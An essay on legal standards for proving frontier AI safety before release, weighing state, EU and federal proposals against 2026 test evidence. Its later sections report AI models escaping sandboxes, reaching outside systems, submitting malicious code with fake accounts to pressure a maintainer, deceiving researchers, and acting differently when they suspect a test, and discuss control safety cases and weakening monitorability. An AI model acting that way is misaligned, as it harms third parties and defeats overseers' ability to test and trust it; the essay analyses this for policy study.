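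*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied fiercely against the bill. It welcomes the audits but notes that auditors will measure each company against its own standards. In the pathogen example, an auditor would fault the company with the strict promise and pass the one with the loose promise.

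CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws of this kind, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. One reason is surely that any company able to train a frontier model can comply with them. Most leading developers had published frameworks before any state required them.

### How New York dropped "unreasonable risk"

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploy" covered the company's own use of the model as well as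 its release to customers, with exceptions for training and testing.

No agency had to approve a model before its release. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, or ask for an injunction. The state would ordinarily have had to persuade the court that the risk was unreasonable. A developer whose tests were inconclusive could therefore have released its model, and the state would have lost if the evidence stayed inconclusive. But the developer couldn't know which risks a judge would later find unreasonable, and the state could sue before anybody was hurt.

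Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but had already negotiated its replacement. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Martin Ebers had raised a similar objection, that developers had no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislators at first couldn't accept. They won some concessions before she signed.

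The amendments of March 2026 repealed the 2025 text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, much as in California, and the maximum fines are a tenth of what they were. The legislature kept a reference to care in its opening findings, where it declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But those findings explain the law's purpose and don't create a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

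The amended act contains one flat prohibition on release. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The rule has the same form as premarket approval for drugs, since the company must file before it may sell, but its requirements take very little work to meet.

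Carnegie Endowment (2026) praises the new version for matching California's law instead of adding to a patchwork, and describes the approach of both laws as "trust but verify". Neither state requires an outside audit, so the laws so far rely more on trust than on verification. Hochul was right that the new duties are much clearer, but the state gave up its power to act against a company that faithfully follows a bad framework, unless another law applies. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the act, has broad authority to make rules and might use it to regain some of that power.

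### Europe's self-judged test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is worded more strictly than any of the state laws. A company that signs it commits to going ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. In form this is affirmative safety, because the burden is on the developer, who must meet it before release.

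The code hasn't stopped frontier releases, because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them first. Regulators can then question the result. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced its systemic risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

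If regulators themselves set the acceptable level of risk at the 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* suggests for loss of control, the same commitment might well block every frontier model, even though the code's wording would hardly need to change.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It followed their Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee as of September.

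The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that it did. These duties are roughly the same as those in the Illinois law.

The new requirement applies to very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor would judge the quality of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It could object that a promise to consider test results is too weak, which the Illinois auditor can't do.

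The assessor's yardstick is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and the only danger is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

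so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The two sides balance at 5%. An assessor who can say only that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 10% has no answer, and for an unprecedented disaster that would be an unusually precise estimate. The bill doesn't specify who loses in that case.

It also does not specify whose benefits count. The developer's revenue, the value to users and the value to the whole economy could easily differ by a factor of ten. If five companies release similar models, each might claim the full $50 billion, although the fifth model adds much less value than the first. Each might also pass with a 4% chance of disaster. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%.

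This test is looser than reasonable care in one way and stricter in another. If a $1 million safeguard would remove all the danger from the model with a 4% chance of a $1 trillion loss, omitting it would be plainly negligent under Learned Hand's formula. Under a literal reading of the bill, the model passes without the safeguard, because its $50 billion of benefits exceeds its $40 billion expected loss. A model with a 10% chance of the same loss fails even if its developer has taken every known precaution. Gabriel Weil expects courts in negligence cases to avoid asking whether an AI system was worth building at all, but the bill would require a private assessor to decide that.

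### Whether a bad assessment stops a release

A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release, and the model could stay on the market throughout the process that follows. The assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, listing any failures and recommending corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe the actions it has taken or intends to take. The assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the company would have to send the Under Secretary a further report within 30 days of receiving the original one. Assessments also follow their own schedule, so a company could release a new model between two of them.

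Under this part of the bill, a company can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, denying the assessor access, missing a report or misrepresenting something, but not for failing the test.

A bad report would still hurt the company, which would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. People suing for negligence could use the report, since the bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place. It might supply the kind of expert criticism that Mark Walters lacked in his case against OpenAI. If the company had promised in its framework not to release a model with inadequate safeguards, releasing one anyway would breach its duty to comply with the framework, and the US Attorney General could seek an injunction. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could perhaps require every framework to include such a promise. The sponsors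 would probably resist that reading, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow.

To get a licence under the bill, an assessor must submit a plan that is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the test. If nobody can yet measure these risks, there might be no adequate plan, and the Under Secretary couldn't license anyone. But developers wouldn't need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients. An impossible standard would therefore prevent assessments but allow releases, the opposite of what happened with California's moratorium on nuclear plants.

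Licensed assessors would face pressure to be both lenient and strict. The developer chooses which assessor to retain, which favours lenient ones. But the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the assessor shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry it out. That favours strict assessors, or at least those that recommend many fixes. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard of proof.

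In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law. Those limits would still displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, calls this "a bold bet" because the federal version might not survive review. It also objects that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. Without those protections, employees could be fired for reporting a danger to the Under Secretary.

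### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government when it seeks to stop a model. If an assessor finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including a small one. An emergency order could suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it.

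The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would last at most 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Anyone bound by an order who violated it would owe up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

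These limits are weaker than they look. The Secretary would decide the outcome of the hearing and could choose the officer who conducts it. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", which isn't one of the three usual standards of proof. The nearest precedent is discouraging for developers, because the Supreme Court's definition of substantial evidence also relies on the word "adequate", and *Biestek* showed how little that can require.

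The word "imminent" may not limit the Secretary much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might well require more urgency. If it didn't, then because the emergency power doesn't mention benefits, the Secretary could suspend the earlier example's model, with its 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, even though an assessor had passed it.

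The bill would also restrain the government. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. A company could sue over informal restrictions imposed for that reason. An order would also have to describe the source of the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The Cato Institute found this kind of explanation missing in the summer of 2026.

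### A duty of care that nobody has defined

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. They were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026; also carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Government auditors could also test the products. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable".

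That gap is normal in negligence law, because a jury fills it after an accident. The Senate proposal would combine the duty with a power to act before an accident. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, that companies could challenge the decision in federal court, and that the negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The negotiators had not published any text.

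The importance of the missing definition depends on whether a company can release its model while the meaning of "reasonable" is in dispute. If it may release the model unless the government blocks it, the uncertainty may lead to some legal fees and perhaps a lawsuit. If it must wait until the Secretary accepts its proof, the same uncertainty could keep the model off the market indefinitely. The reported terms suggest the first arrangement, but a request for proof could have the same effect as the second if companies thought it unwise to release anything before the Secretary had replied.

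Thune argued that Congress could set guardrails against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. President Trump said existing authorities were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already reported disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the parties had no agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

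In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a court in Washington before stopping a model, instead of its own hearing officer as under the FRONTIER Act. The two bills set nearly the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, but Anthropic's also requires the threat to be imminent. It gives developers the most protection of any proposal that allows a model to be stopped. It would work well against a model that had begun attacking hospitals, but much less well against one that might help somebody make a pathogen next year, because the government would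 have to prove that the danger exists and is imminent, while the developer holds most of the evidence.

That problem affects every measure that puts the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act has the best answer, since the assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and large developers would report to the Under Secretary every three months on the risks of their internal models. The government could still lose a dispute over an uncertain risk, but it would have enough information to argue its case. California and New York also require reports on internal use, though no outsider checks them.

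### An open ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose an explicit ban on developing or deploying superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill. A company could not get an exception by presenting evidence of safety. A company that violated the act would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

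The difficulty is the definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call that human-level AI. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how broad the range must be. Frontier models already outperform most people on a wide range of written tasks, so a regulator could argue that some products now on sale are illegal. A second, narrower definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer could dispute whether its model meets either definition, and the summary doesn't specify who would have to prove it.

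For other advanced AI, the bill would pause development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. As with California's nuclear law, developers couldn't end the pause by making their products safer. But this condition is much easier to meet, because the government has to hire staff and write rules, not solve a technical problem. A president who opposed the agency could neglect it, which would prolong the pause, or approve a two-page rule, which would end the pause quickly.

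The Future of Life Institute also separates its proposed ban on the most dangerous systems from its requirements for all others. Legislators can support one and reject the other, which makes their choice clearer than a strict safety test would. But Sanders and Casar leave the most important detail to the agency. Their summary requires "safe and secure" development without specifying what a company would have to show, so the pause could end with anything from a requirement to publish frameworks, as in California, to a standard of proof that no developer could meet.

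## What frontier developers can show today, tested against each standard

No American law required Anthropic to prove that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were safe before it released them on 9 November 2026. But the company had a lot of evidence, so the release is a good test of the four standards. The two names refer to one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

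### The evidence a developer could file

A developer's file would start with capability tests, which measure how much harm the model could help somebody do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but he calls such ratings "a function of vibes" and wants to know what score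 would have met the threshold.

He disputes a different decision, about whether AI speeds up AI research enough that the company should treat the model as more dangerous. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If a law set the limit at 2, this estimate probably wouldn't be enough for a developer that had to prove it was below the limit, or for a government that had to prove the developer was above it.

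The file would also include tests of the safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it added extra biological safeguards. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that would let somebody do severe damage. It also kept a wide safety margin in its cyber safeguards while working to block fewer harmless requests.

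Alignment assessments test whether the model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as "low". One of the tests used a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a big improvement, but 3.1% adds up for an agent that works all day. With 50 independent opportunities of this kind, the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79%. (Sandboxes in ordinary use should be stronger, so this doesn't predict how often a customer's agent would break out.)

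OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Reuters reported that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to Gangwar (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). Current tests can therefore stop a valuable product. But OpenAI set its own standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how high they were.

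Outside evaluation would help with that, though developers mostly choose whether to allow it. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). METR tested that model too, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment.

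Finally, an honest developer would include incidents in its file. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic searched its own records after the July disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

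AISI also had an incident that month, after it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. The model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after making the changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had required those tests before release, every developer would have had to wait for AISI to make its testing environment more secure.

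### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case needs an argument that connects the test results. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried to make one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR independently reviewed the argument.

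The company's confidence has since fallen. In April 2026 Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors were dangerous at the model's level of ability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also said it didn't plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

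Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the August rating, is close in form to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably couldn't misbehave seriously without Anthropic noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also argues that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

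The first claim supports several of the others. Anthropic infers that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because it hasn't seen any, which is good evidence only if it would have seen it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first claim is true. If it is true, severe misalignment has a probability of 0.1%, and the company's defences would fail against it 10% of the time. If it is false, the two figures are 5% and 80%. The chance of a catastrophe is then

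0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is false. An analyst who averaged each probability first and then multiplied the averages would get only 0.1%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a regulator would have to examine the first claim with particular care.

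Researchers disagree about how strong such a case can become. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) outlines one that doesn't depend on the model being well aligned. A red team builds a model that tries to steal data, and the developer measures how often its monitoring stops the theft. The developer then argues that the real model would be no better at stealing data than the red team's model. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't manage to make the strongest kind of safety case, which would show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. Both could be right, because Korbak and colleagues' example covers a single danger inside one company, as Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming does, while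 Greenblatt is writing about the total risk.

An outside reviewer could at least look for gaps in the argument. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

### What a clean test record can prove

If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, as with the drug tested on 3,000 patients. To support a rate below one in a million at the same confidence level, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

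If people have a billion conversations a year with a model, a failure rate of one in a million still allows 1,000 failures a year. A developer that wanted to hold the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 would need a rate per conversation below 1 in 100 trillion. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take 300 trillion trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 30 would, and 30 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Misuse may have no fixed rate to measure, because attackers look for a prompt that works and then share it.

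Failures are much easier to establish than their absence. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%, which was enough to show that it did so often. The true rate in that exercise was probably between about 11% and 35%. If all 43 runs had been clean, AISI could have concluded only that the rate was below about 7%.

A rate also depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic found its first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no new cases as bad as the four already known. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably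 had no opportunity to break into anything. A law with a numerical limit would have to define what counts as an opportunity to fail as well as what counts as a failure.

### When the model suspects a test

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

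A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought, so Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to check whether it had. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, these tools suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the change in behaviour.

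Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials without a failure, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result supports a failure rate below 0.3%. If only the other 40 trials resemble real use, it supports a rate below 7.5%. The first interpretation may well be correct for Claude, which Anthropic encourages to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But a developer with the burden of proof can't assume that.

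The AISI incident raises the same difficulty. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the exercise in simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had noticed the test.

Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, and advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure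 even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

### The same file under each standard

The table applies each standard to a file like Anthropic's for the 5.2 models. The open-weights column is hypothetical, because Anthropic has not published the weights.

| Standard | Misuse of Fable 5.2 | Loss of control | If the weights were open | A much weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Probably met | Probably met | Doubtful | Met |
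| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Within reach | Not yet | Not met | Probably met |
| Substantial evidence, in court review | Enough to approve or refuse | Enough to approve or refuse | Easier to refuse | Harder to refuse |
| Substantial evidence, in drug law | Within reach with new trials | Not met | Not met | Within reach for narrow claims |
| Demonstrated safety | Not met | Not met | Not met | Possible for narrow claims |

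### Reasonable care

Anthropic could probably show reasonable care. It ran many kinds of tests, let outsiders run others, added safeguards where it found dangerous abilities, and searched its records after a rival reported an incident. To win a negligence case, an injured person would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and Anthropic did not. In a misuse case, that might be fixing a known jailbreak.

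The industry has fewer settled practices for loss of control, and that usually helps the defendant. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that advantage a little, because no developer can now claim that it couldn't have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment. AISI has adopted real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access for its own evaluations, and a jury might treat both as precautions that any careful tester would take.

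A plaintiff's lawyer's best material would be Anthropic's own publications. In April the company wrote that its rigour would be insufficient for more capable models, and the lawyer would ask what it had changed by the time it released them. The lawyer could also argue that the burden of measuring the effect of evaluation awareness, as Cheema recommends, is small compared with the harm it might prevent, so reasonable care requires it under Learned Hand's formula. The defence would reply that the company had disclosed its weaknesses and that misbehaviour in the sandbox test had fallen from 39% to 3.1%. I expect most juries would accept this defence, but a jury sitting after a catastrophe might not.

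An open release would be much harder to defend, because the case for Fable's safety against misuse depends on safeguards that anyone with the weights could remove. The developer could argue that similar open models would appear soon anyway. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But every developer could make the same argument, and a delay of several months gives defenders useful time to repair their software.

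Weaker models present little difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low and notes that the company already had more capable models. The risk was still higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so the standard of care should rise even for models behind the frontier.

### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

An agency that applied the nuclear standard would first have to decide how much protection is adequate, and nobody has done that for AI in the United States. If the agency wrote detailed rules, as the NRC did for reactors, a developer could show that it had followed them. Otherwise, the agency would have to judge the whole safety case.

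A regulator could reasonably find the assurance against misuse of Fable sufficient if it set a level of risk that a real product can meet. Outside experts can attack the safeguards, and Anthropic can block a user or change a classifier within hours of discovering a jailbreak. The regulator would still need the results of attacks by people the developer had not chosen.

For loss of control, the evidence isn't good enough yet. Anthropic raised its own rating of this risk because incidents had made it less certain. It also lists as limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Both limitations directly affect the main argument. The developer would still need evidence that its tests predict behaviour in use. It could perhaps predict the rate of some minor misbehaviour before release,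 then compare the prediction with what customers' agents did.

Limiting access would help much less with loss of control than with misuse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to assess that earlier model for loss of control as well as misuse, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected defenders. In its August report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from misalignment more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. A licence required only at release would therefore not cover Model 2.

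The best reply is that the nuclear standard has never required this much. The AEC let the builders of Fermi 1 start construction even though its safety advisers were noncommittal, and the courts have refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Mowshowitz, who criticises many of Anthropic's ratings, tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. An agency could take such judgements seriously and give the model more access in stages, as Fermi 1's owners had to raise its power in steps. That would be defensible for a model with a few vetted users, but less so for Fable, which millions of people could connect to their own systems on the first day.

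### Substantial evidence before a court

If an agency approved Fable 5.2 on this file, a court that asked only for substantial evidence would almost certainly uphold the decision, because Anthropic's tests and METR's findings are far more than a scintilla. The court would probably uphold a refusal too. The agency could cite the 96% figure, the nine runs out of 43 in which an older model, Mythos 5, went beyond its task, and the limitations Anthropic itself published.

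The result would be much the same for misuse and for loss of control. The agency could more easily defend refusing a model with open weights, because its safeguards can be removed. It would have more trouble defending the refusal of a weak model, because suspicion alone isn't substantial evidence.

The standard still constrains the agency. A court has to consider the whole record, including the evidence against the agency's conclusion, and it can overturn an unexplained decision. An agency that gave the same reasons for approving Mythos 5.2 and refusing Sonnet 5 would probably lose. But a competent agency lawyer could usually write an adequate explanation for either approving or refusing a frontier model, so a developer would learn little from the statute about its chances of approval.

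### Substantial evidence as the FDA uses it

Much of the file is the wrong kind of evidence to count as "substantial evidence" under drug law. The statements from participants who said they couldn't have finished without Mythos 5.2 are testimonials, and the graders' figure of 15 working days is an estimate. A controlled trial would need comparable teams working without the model, a danger threshold fixed in advance, and more participants. If 16 people attempt a task with the model's help and none succeeds, the result rules out only a success rate above about 17%.

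The safeguards are easier to study, and Anthropic already has what it needs for a good trial. It could randomly assign 600 skilled testers to Fable or Mythos, which differ mainly in their safeguards, and give them harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. If many testers succeeded with Mythos and none of the 300 using Fable did, the trial would support the claim that fewer than 1% of such testers would succeed with Fable. This would be an adequate and well-controlled investigation of one claim about one set of attackers, and it wouldn't require new science. With open weights, the trial would have to cover every cheap modification somebody might make, and nobody could list them all.

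Nothing comparable exists for loss of control. Researchers ran real experiments when they repeated the AISI incident in simulation, but they were investigating a known failure. A developer that ran the same experiments and found no failures would still have to show that the model hadn't recognised that it was being tested.

The FDA has accepted comparisons with earlier patients where a conventional trial would have been unethical, so an AI regulator might accept Mythos 5 as a comparison for Mythos 5.2. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and the FDA now expects only one trial plus confirmatory evidence for most drugs. I think the comparison is a reasonable way to show that the newer model behaves better in a weakened sandbox, but it doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Unlike a drug, a model can also voice suspicion that it is being tested, and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than other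 recent Claude models.

### Demonstrated safety

A law that required developers to literally demonstrate safety before release would block Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and every other frontier model. Developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). A numerical limit of 1 in 100,000 wouldn't help, because nobody can run enough trials to confirm it and no published safety case supports a number that small.

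The answer is the same for misuse and loss of control, but for different reasons. Somebody may always find a new jailbreak that allows misuse, while for loss of control the developer can't yet show that its tests would reveal the problem. Vetting customers would reduce the risk of misuse but not eliminate it, and releasing the model's weights openly would increase both risks.

A much weaker model might pass if the law accepted proof that the model can't do dangerous tasks. A developer could give the model every tool and the best available help, show that it still couldn't complete any step of a dangerous task, and argue that misusing it would add nothing to what people can already do. But the developer would have to repeat the tests as other people found better ways to use the model.

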